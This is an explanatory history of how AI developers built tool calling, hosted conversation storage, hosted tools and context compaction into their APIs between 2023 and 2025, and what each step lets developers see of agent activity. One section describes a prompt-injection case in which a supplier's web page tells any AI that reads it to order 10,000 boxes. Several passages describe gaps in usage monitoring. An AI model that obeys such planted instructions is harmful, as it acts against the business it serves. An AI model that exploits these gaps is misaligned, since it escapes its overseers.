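# How AI developers took agent-building into their own APIs, 2023–2025, and what that let them see

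## How open-source projects turned language models into agents

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs repeatedly and connects to tools, so that the model can choose and take several actions toward a goal. The best-known early agents came from open-source projects in late 2022 and early 2023, chiefly LangChain, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, rather than from the companies that trained the models. Their developers wrote code around models they paid to use, mostly OpenAI's.

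Over the next two and a half years, the model developers (the companies that train models and sell access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) built the same machinery into their own products. By October 2025, according to Fortune's *Early AI darling LangChain is now a unicorn* (2025), all three offered built-in versions of what had once set LangChain apart. The shift affects oversight as well as business. Model developers try to find out how customers use their models, partly to catch misuse, but they can't see much of what an agent does when its code runs on a customer's machine. Whether moving the code in-house let them see more depends on which programs run where and what text passes between those programs.

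### An API request and the code around it

An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another, usually over the internet. An application builder is a person or firm that makes a product using a developer's model. The builder's code sends the developer a request containing an access key, the name of a model and some text. For chat models, the text is a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for input, and "assistant" for the model's earlier replies. The developer runs the model on that text on its own servers, sends back more text and charges for the service.

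In early 2023, the model kept nothing from one request to the next, so the builder's code had to send the history again. A survey of agent designs by Weng (2023) reprints the messages sent to OpenAI by GPT-Engineer, a project for generating software from a description. When the program moved from clarifying the task to writing the code, it sent the whole earlier conversation again under a new system message.

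A model in this position cannot look anything up. If asked for today's price of cardboard boxes, it may produce a plausible number or a sentence about checking a website, but either way it does nothing beyond producing text.

A scaffold, or harness, is the code that turns a model's text into actions. It puts a list of tools into the prompt and searches the model's reply for a tool call, which is a request to run one of those tools with particular arguments. It then runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This cycle is called the agent loop. The scaffold also stores any information needed beyond a single prompt and controls when the loop ends. Outsiders could write scaffolds because none of this requires access to the inside of the model.

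### ReAct

Researchers had connected language models to tools before. WebGPT (2021) navigated web pages to answer questions, and its training relied on costly human feedback. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) described an architecture from the Israeli company AI21 Labs that combines language models with separate knowledge and reasoning modules, such as a calculator or a currency converter. Their group trained a model to call a calculator and found, as Weng recounts, that it could not reliably pick the right numbers out of a word problem.

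All of that involved further training. ReAct, published in October 2022, needed only a prompt. (Toolformer, a system from early 2023, went back to training: the model itself proposed API calls to insert into its training text, and a call stayed in only if it improved the model's output.) Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, took PaLM-540B, a Google model, left it unchanged, and showed it between one and six worked examples of a task. Each example interleaved three kinds of text:

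- A *thought* is free text about what to do next, such as breaking a question into parts.
- An *action* is a command from a fixed list.
- An *observation* is the result, which comes from the environment and not from the model.

For questions answered from Wikipedia, the list had three commands. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a page, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish" submitted an answer and ended the task. An ordinary agent picks each action from a set *A* based on its context, which is everything it has observed and done so far. ReAct enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L* is called a thought. It changes nothing in the world and produces no observation, but it joins the context and so affects the next command. The researchers limited the agent to seven steps on one set of questions and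 five on another, after finding that more steps did not help.

ReAct's gains varied by task. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71 percent of games, compared with 45 percent for the best prompt without thoughts. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored 27.4 percent, slightly above the version without thoughts (25.7) but below a model that reasoned from memory without tools (29.4). Yao and colleagues read a sample of the HotpotQA failures and attributed 47 percent to faulty reasoning, which included cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and action. In another 23 percent, the search returned nothing useful.

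*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's successes. It attributes performance on tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test task, rather than to the interleaving of thought and action. Even swapping in synonyms could disrupt the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as an account of how models plan, but it matters much less for the text format that the open-source projects adopted, in which a model can request an action and a program can supply the result.

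### LangChain, AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Harrison Chase started LangChain as a side project in the fall of 2022. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) recalls a single package of about 800 lines that collected patterns he had seen other people use. By 22 November 2022, about a week before ChatGPT was released, LangChain (2022) had documented an agent that used ReAct to choose among any number of tools "based solely on the tool's description".

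A tool is an ordinary function with a name and a one-sentence description of its use, and it can wrap nearly anything, from a search service to a calculator. The default prompt in LangChain lists the names and descriptions, then sets out the format: a line starting "Thought:", a line starting "Action:" with the name of a tool, and a line starting "Action Input:". The scaffold runs the tool and adds a line starting "Observation:". The cycle repeats until the model writes "Final Answer:" or the loop reaches its maximum number of iterations. Unlike the original ReAct prompts, this one has no worked examples, to which the 2024 critique attributes the results.

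The library spread quickly. Chase and a co-founder started a company in February 2023, and that April LangChain's *Announcing our $10M seed round led by Benchmark* put the project at more than 20,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, with over 350 contributors. Stars are bookmarks and a weak measure of use. The 80 million monthly downloads that Chase reported in October 2025 are a better sign, though that figure doesn't count individual users.

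Unlike LangChain, which supplied components for building agents, AutoGPT was a finished agent that anyone with a terminal and a credit card could run. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small company called Significant Gravitas, uploaded it on 30 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). The user typed in a name, a description and a few goals, and the model worked out the intermediate steps. The system message, which Weng reprints, contained an instruction to decide everything without the user's help and a list of 20 commands. With these the model could search Google, browse a page, write and delete files, run Python code, post a tweet, start other agents to do part of the work, or end its own run with the "Task complete" command.

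The same message warned that short-term memory was limited to roughly 4,000 words and advised saving important information to files. For longer-term memory, AutoGPT could use a vector database, which stores each passage with a list of numbers representing its meaning. The scaffold could use these numbers to find the stored passages closest to the current topic and paste them into the next prompt. According to the instructions for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the program paused by default after each step so the user could approve the next command. The instructions advised against using "continuous mode", which removed the pause.

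BabyAGI was smaller, at 140 lines including comments and blanks. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist who told Kahn that he was an investor first and not a software developer, had been trying to automate the founding of a company. He contributed the task queue. The script takes the first task from a list, has the model carry it out, and stores the result in a vector database. It then calls the model again to write new tasks based on the result, and once more to put the list in order. The original only produced text when carrying out a task, so "contact the supplier" yielded a paragraph about contacting the supplier. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a page on rebuilding the script with LangChain's parts, also shows that without tools the program draws up a sensible task list but delivers nothing concrete.

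Both projects became popular. Nakajima told Kahn he was surprised when other developers started running his code. According to the project's own notes, reprinted on Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*, the original dates from March 2023 and has since been moved to an archive. AutoGPT had 188,200 GitHub stars in late November 2026, according to Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*, but only 826 of those had been added in the previous two months. It is much harder to know how many people got useful work out of either program. AutoGPT's own instructions described it as an experiment that might perform poorly in real business settings. One computer scientist Kahn interviewed thought the most immediate danger was accidentally running up a bill with OpenAI.

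### Why the parsing kept breaking

All of these tool-using scaffolds depended on a program parsing the model's text. LangChain's early agent code allowed little variation in format. It first checked whether the reply contained "Final Answer:" and, if so, ended the loop, even when the same reply also requested a tool. Otherwise it looked for "Action: " followed by "Action Input: ", with that exact spelling and capitalisation, and treated everything after "Action Input:" as the argument. If the model added a closing remark to a search request, the remark became part of the query. If the pattern did not match, the code raised an error with the message "Could not parse LLM output".

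AutoGPT required JSON, a notation for structured data that a program can't read if one bracket is missing. Weng observed that a lot of AutoGPT's code dealt with parsing formats, as did much of the agent demo code of the time.

Models trained to continue text will usually follow a format, but occasional failures add up over a task that takes several replies. If each reply has a 95 percent chance of parsing, and the failures are independent, a six-reply task finishes without an error about 74 percent of the time. According to LangChain's *Handle parsing errors*, a malformed reply made the agent fail outright by default. A contributor's May 2023 fix in LangChain's code identifies gpt-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's cheaper chat model, as prone to dropping the required labels. The fix tells the model which label is missing and lets it try again, which requires another model call. In June 2023 OpenAI released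 its own remedy, function calling, which the programmer Simon Willison described as in effect the ReAct pattern with models fine-tuned to carry it out.

### An order from one of three suppliers

Suppose a small manufacturer wants an agent to compare three suppliers of cardboard boxes and email an order to the best one. The application builder runs an open-source scaffold like LangChain on an office computer and pays for a commercial model. The scaffold offers three tools: a web lookup, a script runner and an email function. If nothing goes wrong, the job takes six model calls and five tool calls.

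| Model call | What the model's reply contains | What the office computer does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request to look up supplier A | Fetches A's page, adds the text to the prompt |
| 2 | Request to look up supplier B | Fetches B's page, adds the text |
| 3 | Request to look up supplier C | Fetches C's page, adds the text |
| 4 | A short script comparing price and delivery time | Runs the script, adds the output |
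| 5 | Request to email an order to supplier B | Sends the email, adds a confirmation |
| 6 | Final answer: order placed with B | Ends the loop, shows the answer |

The model runs six times, each time on the developer's servers. Everything in the right-hand column runs on the office computer or on machines it contacts, such as the suppliers' websites and the email provider. The developer's servers never connect to a supplier, run the script or access the email account.

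The AI developer receives a great deal of text because each request repeats the history. It receives supplier A's page five times, in calls 2 through 6, supplier B's page four times, supplier C's three times, the script's output twice and the email confirmation once. That is fifteen deliveries of five results, and this repetition is one reason long agent runs were expensive. The developer also sees only what the scaffold passes on. If the email provider rejects the order but the builder's function returns "sent" anyway, the sixth request contains the word "sent". If the builder's code stops as soon as the email has gone out, there is no sixth request, and the developer has a request to send an email but no record of the outcome.

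Usage monitoring and safety frameworks both bear on this traffic. In usage monitoring, a developer examines how people use its deployed models, through automated classifiers, summaries or human review. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to tests, thresholds and safeguards. Developers received agent traffic well before they sold agent products of their own. AutoGPT needed a paid OpenAI account or access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and every call sent AutoGPT's goals and list of available commands to whichever company hosted the model, though how long that company kept the text is a separate question.

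## Function calling: tool requests become part of the API

Scaffolds kept failing to pick tool requests out of the model's text, and on 13 June 2023 OpenAI took over that job. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced new versions of the company's two main chat models, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. OpenAI had fine-tuned (further trained) both to recognise when a message called for a function, meaning a tool written by the application builder, and to reply with JSON arguments that fit the function's description. OpenAI now uses "function calling" and "tool calling" interchangeably.

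The release added two parameters to the API request. `functions` lists the available tools, each with a name, a description and a JSON Schema. JSON Schema is a standard notation for the fields a piece of JSON should contain and the kind of value each can hold. `function_call` lets the builder leave the choice to the model, require a particular function, or rule out function calls. In one of OpenAI's examples, a request to email Anya about coffee becomes a call to `send_email` with a recipient and a body. In another, a question about the month's top ten customers becomes a call to `get_customers_by_revenue` with dates and a limit.

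The model still reads and writes text. According to OpenAI's current guide, *Function calling*, the API inserts the tool descriptions into the system message in a syntax the model learned in training, and bills them as input. LangChain's prompt did something very similar, but now OpenAI chooses the format, trains the model on it, and turns the reply into structured data before sending it back. Only the prompt template and the parser moved to OpenAI's servers.

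### One supplier lookup in two formats

The first step in the cardboard-box example is to fetch supplier A's page. With function calling, the builder's code sends OpenAI the user's instruction along with this entry in `functions`:

```json
{
  "name": "look_up_supplier",
  "description": "Fetch a supplier's page of box prices",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier": {"type": "string", "enum": ["A", "B", "C"]}
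    },
    "required": ["supplier"]
  }
}
```

The model's reply contains a tool call instead of an answer:

```json
{
  "function_call": {
    "name": "look_up_supplier",
    "arguments": "{\"supplier\": \"A\"}"
  }
}
```

The builder's code reads the function name, decodes the arguments from a JSON string and fetches the page. It adds the page's text to the list of messages as the result of `look_up_supplier`, then sends the whole list back to OpenAI with the function descriptions. The model replies with a request for supplier B.

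| | ReAct text, as in LangChain | Function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's description | In the prompt, in the scaffold's own layout | In `functions`, with a schema |
| Model's request | "Action: look_up_supplier", then "Action Input: A" | A field with a name and arguments |
| How the scaffold finds the request | Searches the reply for the labels | Reads the field |
| What fetches the page | The builder's code | The builder's code |
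| How the result goes back | After the label "Observation:" | In a message marked as a function's result |
| Sign that the task is over | The words "Final Answer:" | A reply with no function call |

In function calling, the builder's code runs the function, not OpenAI. OpenAI's guide tells builders "you must execute it and return the result". The builder also remained responsible for the code that sends the next request, counts the steps and stops after too many.

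### Making the arguments reliable

A week after OpenAI released function calling, Virtualization Review's *New OpenAI Functions Flop Amid 'More Stupid' Dev Complaints* (2023) reported that it was failing for some developers. In the top thread on OpenAI's forum that week, a user complained that the new GPT-3.5 was significantly worse in French. Disappointed users are more likely to post, so forum complaints don't show how often failures occurred. Still, OpenAI acknowledged in a July update that a new model could get worse at some tasks even as most of its metrics improved, and it kept the older versions available for at least nine months longer than planned.

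Even when the model chose the right function, its arguments could be malformed. *OpenAI Function Calling*, a lesson from the online school DeepLearning.AI, warns that OpenAI trained the model to return JSON but did not strictly enforce the format. OpenAI's 2024 forum post *Introducing Structured Outputs* acknowledged that replies that didn't match the builder's schema had been a challenge since function calling came out.

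In November 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, which could request several functions in one reply. These parallel calls let the supplier agent request all three pages at once, so the job takes four model calls instead of six. The office computer still makes five tool calls, and OpenAI still receives all five results. But because the builder's code resends the history fewer times, OpenAI receives twelve copies of those results in total instead of fifteen.

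The same release added JSON mode, for replies outside function calling. OpenAI said it ensured valid JSON, which doesn't guarantee the right fields. In *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, Willison (2024) disputed OpenAI's claim because, in his experience, both JSON mode and function calling usually produced valid JSON, but neither guaranteed it.

On 6 August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a guarantee that a function's arguments would match its schema if the builder set `strict` to true in the function's definition. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, the older gpt-4-0613 scored below 40 percent. Further training brought a new model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to 93 percent, and constrained decoding raised that to 100. Because the schemas were difficult, the older model's score doesn't mean that most ordinary function calls had been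 failing.

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the schema. OpenAI's software first converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can describe structures nested inside one another. After every token, it works out which tokens the grammar permits next and reduces the probability of all the others to zero. If *V* is the set of permitted tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's original probability for token *t*, the new probability is

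*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ<sub>*v*∈*V*</sub> *p*(*v*) if *t* is in *V*, and 0 otherwise.

In the supplier example, once the model has written the field name "supplier" and an opening quotation mark, it can only continue with A, B or C. It can't name supplier D or add a closing remark to the query, a mistake that used to corrupt searches in LangChain, but it can still pick the wrong supplier. OpenAI's guarantee also didn't apply if the model refused the request or ran out of space before finishing, and at launch it didn't cover parallel calls.

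### Google and Anthropic

Google shipped its version six months after OpenAI. *It's time for developers and enterprises to build with Gemini Pro* (Banks and Gokturk, 2023) listed function calling among the features of the Gemini API when it opened on 13 December 2023. The API's change log (Google, 2023) gives the same date and lists the feature as a beta. Developers describe their tools in "function declarations". Google's *How to Interact with APIs Using Function Calling in Gemini* explains that they then use the model's structured output to call another API and return that API's response to the model.

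Anthropic followed in 2024, when *Claude can now use tools* announced general availability of the feature for all the Claude 3 models after a beta period. The Decoder's *Anthropic makes its Claude 3 family more versatile through tool use* (2024) dates this to 31 May, as does Bardoliwalla (2024) in *Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and tool use are generally available*, Google Cloud's notice that customers could use the feature on its platform too. Anthropic wrote, loosely, that Claude would select a tool and, when appropriate, execute the action. For a tool the builder had defined, Claude returned a request and the builder's code carried it out. Claude 3 could not make parallel calls, which Anthropic added with the Claude 4 models in 2025.

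Less than a year after OpenAI's release, all three companies had an interface in which the builder submits named tools with schemas and the model returns a tool's name and arguments.

### Where the idea came from

Function calling uses the same mechanism as ReAct, as Willison pointed out on the day of the release. His comparison is the best-known evidence for the claim that OpenAI absorbed the idea from open-source projects. But a shared mechanism doesn't show that one came from the other, and ReAct itself did not come from those projects. Of the seven researchers who wrote it, five worked at Google Research and two at Princeton, and the lead author did the work during a Google internship.

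The ReAct paper also reported similar training eight months before OpenAI's release. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of Google's PaLM model on 3,000 runs in which ReAct had reached the correct answer. The fine-tuned version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) outperformed every prompting method they tried on the version with 62 billion.

A second piece of evidence comes from a comment under *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, a June 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter wrote that the AutoGPT team was seeing significant improvements in accuracy and reliability after replacing its "hacky approach" with function calling, but called this anecdotal. Auto-GPT's *v0.4.3 alpha*, the notes for the release that merged support for OpenAI's functions, describes the work as groundwork for future compatibility and reports no measured gain.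 Other changes could also have helped. According to AutoGPT's *Releases*, version 0.4.1, which came out shortly before, had already fixed several JSON problems and made the choice of commands more dependable.

There was real demand for function calling. On the day of the announcement, someone opened a request titled *Function Calling* (2023) in SuperAGI, another open-source agent project, predicting that the feature would make tools "a lot more reliable". But even a measured gain in AutoGPT's reliability would show only that open-source agents benefited from the change, not who thought of it first.

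OpenAI's own earlier work is evidence against the absorption story. *WebGPT* (2021), its web-browsing model, predates LangChain by almost a year. OpenAI then launched plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, a week before AutoGPT appeared. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that an outside company could offer a plugin by writing a description of its API and a short file about what the plugin did. ChatGPT gave the model, in its context, the documentation for whichever plugins the user had switched on, and the model could then call them. This was very nearly function calling, except that OpenAI ran the loop. The company named WebGPT and systems from other laboratories as its motivation, and it already planned to let developers use plugins in their own applications.

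That chronology rules out AutoGPT as the source of plugins, but it doesn't rule out LangChain, whose tool-choosing agent had been public for four months. In its plugins announcement, OpenAI said that many developers were experimenting with similar ideas and linked to some of them. Most likely, research groups, several of them inside the large companies, originated the pattern, and LangChain made it easy for any builder to attach any tool. OpenAI then took over the formatting and parsing that builders had been coding themselves.

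The influence of outside work is much clearer for Structured Outputs, which OpenAI wrote was inspired by five open-source libraries: Outlines, jsonformer, Instructor, Guidance and Lark. Willison points out that jsonformer and a similar feature of llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, could already guarantee a format for models with downloadable weights. They intervened in the choice of each token. A ReAct scaffold had needed only text from the developer's model, but this method needed access to a step that closed models didn't expose to builders, so only OpenAI could add the guarantee to GPT-4.

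### Untrusted results and who confirms an action

OpenAI warned with the June 2023 release that a proof-of-concept exploit had shown how instructions in untrusted tool output could lead the model to take unintended actions. Willison noted that this was prompt injection, though OpenAI didn't call it that. Suppose supplier C's web page contains a line telling any AI system that reads it to order 10,000 boxes from C. The builder's code fetches the page and passes it to the model, which may treat the line as an instruction. Marking the text as a function's result shows the model where it came from, but doesn't stop the model from obeying it.

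OpenAI advised builders to take information only from trusted tools and to ask the user to confirm before any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. The builder of the supplier agent can't easily follow the first piece of advice, since the agent's job is to read pages that other companies control. The builder can follow the second by having the agent show the order to an employee before the email goes out. The API does not require confirmation, so a builder who wants an unattended agent can leave it out.

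OpenAI had kept more control over plugins than over function calling. Its testers had found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions or misuse the information they received. OpenAI limited its own browsing plugin to retrieving pages and ran code in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4* says that OpenAI also reviewed plugins before listing them and required users to confirm a plugin's actions before it took them, and objects that none of these safeguards applied to function calling.

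The objection is correct about OpenAI's role but overstates the new danger. Before the release, builders were already connecting OpenAI's models to email and code without review by OpenAI, and AutoGPT could already run without pausing for approval. Function calling made these connections more dependable, and OpenAI left the safeguards to builders. OpenAI did upgrade the standard model names to the new versions on 27 June, the date when the post warns function calling would become the default, but a model could still call only the functions that a builder had described to it.

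OpenAI's later tools still allow that confirmation step. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a method in which the model writes a program that calls tools and returns a smaller result, so the model doesn't have to consider each tool's result in turn. OpenAI recommends direct calls for work that requires approval.

### What became easier to read

Before June 2023, OpenAI already received the text of every tool request made through its models, but each scaffold formatted its requests differently. A program searching that traffic for agents that send email would have had to recognise LangChain's "Action:" lines, AutoGPT's JSON and any other format builders had invented. Function calling puts the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, and the arguments for each call, in labelled fields. An AI developer can count how many customers give a model an email tool, and how often the model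 calls it, without interpreting any prose. OpenAI's announcement gave reliability as the reason for the feature and didn't mention monitoring.

Builders choose the labels, and some are more informative than others. A tool called `send_email` is easy to classify, but one called `run_script` could do almost anything. OpenAI now also supports custom tools, which accept free text instead of JSON fields. Its example is a tool that runs any Python code the model writes. A reviewer has to read the code to find out what such a call would do.

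Good engineering can also reduce the information in a tool request. OpenAI's guide advises builders not to make the model fill in arguments their code already knows. If the application already has the order number for a refund, the model should call `submit_refund` with no arguments, and the builder's code should add the number. The guide also recommends merging functions that always run one after the other. A single tool call can then trigger two actions, only one of which the model requested by name. Both practices make agents more accurate but leave the AI developer with a less complete record of what the agent did.

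The new format had no field for ReAct's thoughts either. Yao and colleagues had presented these thoughts as a way for people to inspect the reasoning behind an action, and to correct it by editing a thought. Anthropic restored something similar in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus began to mark off its reasoning in its output. Anthropic offered this as a debugging aid.

A tool call also does not prove that any action followed. *Wednesday, 14th June 2023* (Willison, 2023), written the day after OpenAI's release, describes a program by Kyle McDonald that used function calling to extract data from news articles by the Los Angeles police. McDonald defined a function whose arguments were the facts he wanted, let the model fill them in, and never ran a function. Willison did the same in his own data-extraction software, defining a function he had "no intention of executing". To OpenAI, such a call has the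 same form as a request to send an email.

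## Hosted memory and hosted tools: from the Assistants API to the Responses API

With function calling, the application builder's scaffold still had to store the conversation, resending all of it with every request, and run the tools. On 6 November 2023 OpenAI released the Assistants API in beta, offering to take over much of both jobs.

Storing conversations and running tools affect oversight differently. A model developer that stores a conversation keeps text it would have received anyway. When it runs a tool, its own servers carry out the action and produce the result, so it no longer relies on the builder's code to report what happened.

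### Assistants, threads and runs

The builder worked with four kinds of object on OpenAI's servers, which OpenAI's *Assistants API deep dive* describes in detail:

- An *assistant* was a saved configuration: a model, a set of instructions and up to 128 tools.
- A *thread* was a saved conversation of up to 100,000 messages. The builder added only the newest message. If the thread outgrew the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), OpenAI's software shortened it and eventually dropped the messages it rated least important.
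- A *run* applied an assistant to a thread. OpenAI's servers called the model, carried out any hosted tools it requested, and called it again until it had finished.
- A *run step* recorded one event within a run, either a new message or a tool call.

A hosted tool is one that the model developer runs on its own servers. The Assistants API started with two. Code Interpreter let the model write Python, run it in a sandbox and revise it after seeing the output. Retrieval, which OpenAI later renamed file search, looked up passages in documents the builder had uploaded. OpenAI pointed out that builders no longer had to split up their documents, maintain a vector database or write a search algorithm.

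| Job in a 2023 scaffold | Assistants API | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the system message and tool list | Assistant | OpenAI, from the builder's settings |
| Keeping the message history | Thread | OpenAI |
| Running the agent loop | Run | OpenAI, with pauses for the builder's functions |
| Logging each action | Run step | OpenAI |
| Searching a vector database | Retrieval | OpenAI |
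| Running Python code | Code Interpreter | OpenAI |
| Running any other tool | Function calling | The builder |

Function calling worked much as before. When the model requested one of the builder's functions, the run paused with the status `requires_action` until the builder's code ran the function and submitted the output. If the output had not arrived within roughly ten minutes of the run's creation, the run expired.

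### Why builders found the design hard to use

In *Why we built the Responses API*, OpenAI's own account of the change, Coffey and Mital (2025) wrote that some builders liked the Assistants API but that it "never achieved mass adoption". They blamed its design, which they called limiting and harder to adopt than Chat Completions, OpenAI's ordinary interface, in which the builder sends a list of messages and gets one message back. OpenAI was promoting a replacement, so it had a reason to criticize the old product, but its sample code supports the criticism.

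Starting a run returned its status rather than an answer, so unless the builder had set up streaming, the code had to check repeatedly whether the run was done. The sample chat program in OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* creates a thread, adds a message, starts a run, checks its status every second and then fetches the newest message in the thread. Chat Completions needed one request for the same exchange. OpenAI also locked the thread during a run, so users couldn't add a message until the run ended.

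The history was also awkward to work with, because a thread could hold only messages, while tool calls went into the run steps. A builder who wanted to know what an agent had done had to combine the two. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI API*, found the replacement "a whole lot more natural" than thinking in threads, messages and runs.

### The Responses API

OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (11 March 2025) introduced the Responses API. The builder sends a request and gets back a list of items, which can be messages, tool calls, tool outputs or pieces of the model's reasoning. The list keeps these items in order, whereas Chat Completions puts text and tool calls into a single message that doesn't show which came first.

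A single request can also cover several turns of the model, as *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes. OpenAI's software assembles the prompt, the earlier conversation and the tool instructions, and passes them to the model. If the model requests a hosted tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the model replies without another request. If the model requests one of the builder's own functions, the response ends, and the builder's scaffold has to run the function and send a new request.

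Builders now have three ways to keep a conversation going. They can resend the history themselves, as in Chat Completions. They can send only the new input with a `previous_response_id`, which identifies the stored response to continue from. Since August 2025, they have also been able to use a Conversation, a stored object that resembles a thread but holds tool calls and their outputs as well as messages.

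Willison considered this storage the most important feature of the new API, because keeping an accurate history by hand gets difficult once tools are involved. The storage doesn't reduce computation, since the model still has to process the earlier conversation, and OpenAI bills all of it as input again even when the builder sends only an ID.

OpenAI also had its own reason to store the conversation. Its newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which the Responses API preserves between calls and Chat Completions discards. Coffey and Mital report that this alone raised GPT-5's score on TAUBench, a test of tool-using customer service agents, by 5 percent.

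Builders get at most a summary of the model's reasoning. Coffey and Mital said the raw text can contain hallucinations and harmful content, and that showing it would help competitors. Function calling had no field for the model's thoughts. Reasoning items add one, but builders can't read the full text in it. In early 2023, builders using an open-source scaffold could read the same thoughts that OpenAI could.

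### Built-in tools and where they run

The Responses API launched with three built-in tools: web search, file search and computer use. Only web search and file search were hosted.

With computer use, the model operates a browser or desktop through its screen. It receives a screenshot and returns a mouse or keyboard action, such as a click at a given position. The builder's code performs the action on a machine the builder controls and sends back a new screenshot. OpenAI therefore receives the screenshots and knows which actions the model returned. At launch the model completed 38.1 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of general computer use on which people score 72.4 percent, and OpenAI recommended human oversight.

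Anthropic had released computer use for Claude five months earlier, in October 2024, and it also required the builder to supply the computer. Willison suspected on the day of OpenAI's launch that its tool worked the same way. It still does, and OpenAI's current guide makes the builder's application responsible for the session, permissions and cleanup. For GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, OpenAI recommends that the model write a short script instead of requesting individual clicks. The builder's code runs the script, which lets a single tool call include loops and conditions. OpenAI offers a browser on its own servers only through a separate product, the Agents API.

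OpenAI brought Code Interpreter to the Responses API in May 2025 and added support for remote MCP servers (*New tools and features in the Responses API*, 2025). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. A company such as Shopify or PayPal can run an MCP server that offers its tools, and the builder gives OpenAI the server's address.

In OpenAI's example, the builder sends the address of a shop's server with the instruction "Add the Blemish Toner Pads to my cart" and receives confirmation that the pads are in the cart. The shop's server, run by a third company, changes the cart. OpenAI's servers relay the request and the result, so the builder's code does nothing between sending the instruction and receiving the reply.

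In February 2026 OpenAI added a hosted shell, which lets the model use the command line in a container, an isolated workspace on OpenAI's servers. Unlike Code Interpreter, which runs only Python, the shell can run programs in other languages and start a web server. Containers also gained network access. Xu and colleagues explained that all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that checks it against a list of permitted sites. The model receives only placeholders for passwords and keys, which the proxy replaces with the real ones in traffic to approved sites.

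With the shell, OpenAI's servers can also handle data that the model never reads. Xu and colleagues advised builders to put large files in the container and let the model pull out the rows it needs. When a command produces too much output, the model gets only the beginning and the end. A monitor that examined only the model's context would miss the middle, even though the whole output had passed through OpenAI's machines.

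Anthropic's tools also "differ primarily by where the code runs", according to its *Tool use with Claude*. Server tools run on Anthropic's infrastructure and include web search and code execution, both of which arrived in 2025. Client tools run in the builder's application. For some of these, such as a command line and a text editor, Anthropic writes the schema but the builder's application runs the code. Anthropic's *Server tools* shows that the API labels a hosted call `server_tool_use` and a client call `tool_use`, so anyone reading a transcript can tell whether a call ran on Anthropic's infrastructure or in the builder's application.

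Google added code execution to the Gemini API in June 2024 and Google Search that October, before either rival had a hosted search tool in its API. It released its computer-use model in October 2025, and again the builder's code carried out the model's actions.

Builders can use hosted tools and still keep an open-source scaffold. LangChain offers Anthropic's hosted tools through its own package, and according to its instructions, the builder needs no code to execute them. An agent can therefore run in LangChain on an office computer while Anthropic runs the agent's searches.

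### Tasks that run for a long time

An agent that works for several minutes can outlast an ordinary internet connection. Background mode, which OpenAI added in May 2025, starts the task and returns at once. The builder's code then checks back later or streams the progress. Runs in the Assistants API worked in much the same way, but builders can now choose this mode for the jobs that need it.

Long tasks also fill the context window. AutoGPT dealt with this by telling the model to save important information to files, and the Assistants API by dropping old messages. In OpenAI's newer method, compaction, a model trained for the purpose condenses the conversation so far into a single item that uses fewer tokens. The next context window starts with this item and some of the more valuable earlier material.

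OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the first version of context compaction to December 2025. In that version, the builder's code sends the full context to OpenAI and gets a shorter one back. Since February 2026, OpenAI's servers can also compact the context automatically in the middle of a response. They do this when the conversation passes a threshold that the builder sets (200,000 tokens in one of OpenAI's samples), and the model then continues.

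AutoGPT's users could open the files that held its notes, which were cruder than OpenAI's compacted item. The compacted item is encrypted, and OpenAI's *Compaction* describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A builder can store the item and send it back but can't check what it preserves, including whether an instruction such as "ask before ordering" survived. A builder who wants to know has to keep the original messages as well.

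### What went back to the builder's code

OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, a year after giving notice. Its migration guide maps assistants to "prompts", threads to Conversations, runs to responses and run steps to items. According to the guide, "Your application code now handles orchestration (history pruning, tool loop, retries)".

The move from the Assistants API to the Responses API gave builders some control over the agent loop, but only a limited amount. Under both APIs, the builder's code executes the functions the builder defines. An Assistants run waited on OpenAI's servers for the function's output, then resumed automatically. With the Responses API, the builder's code has to start the next response, so the builder controls whether the agent takes another step. OpenAI still runs the loop for hosted tools, and since it introduced compaction, builders can also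 let OpenAI prune the history.

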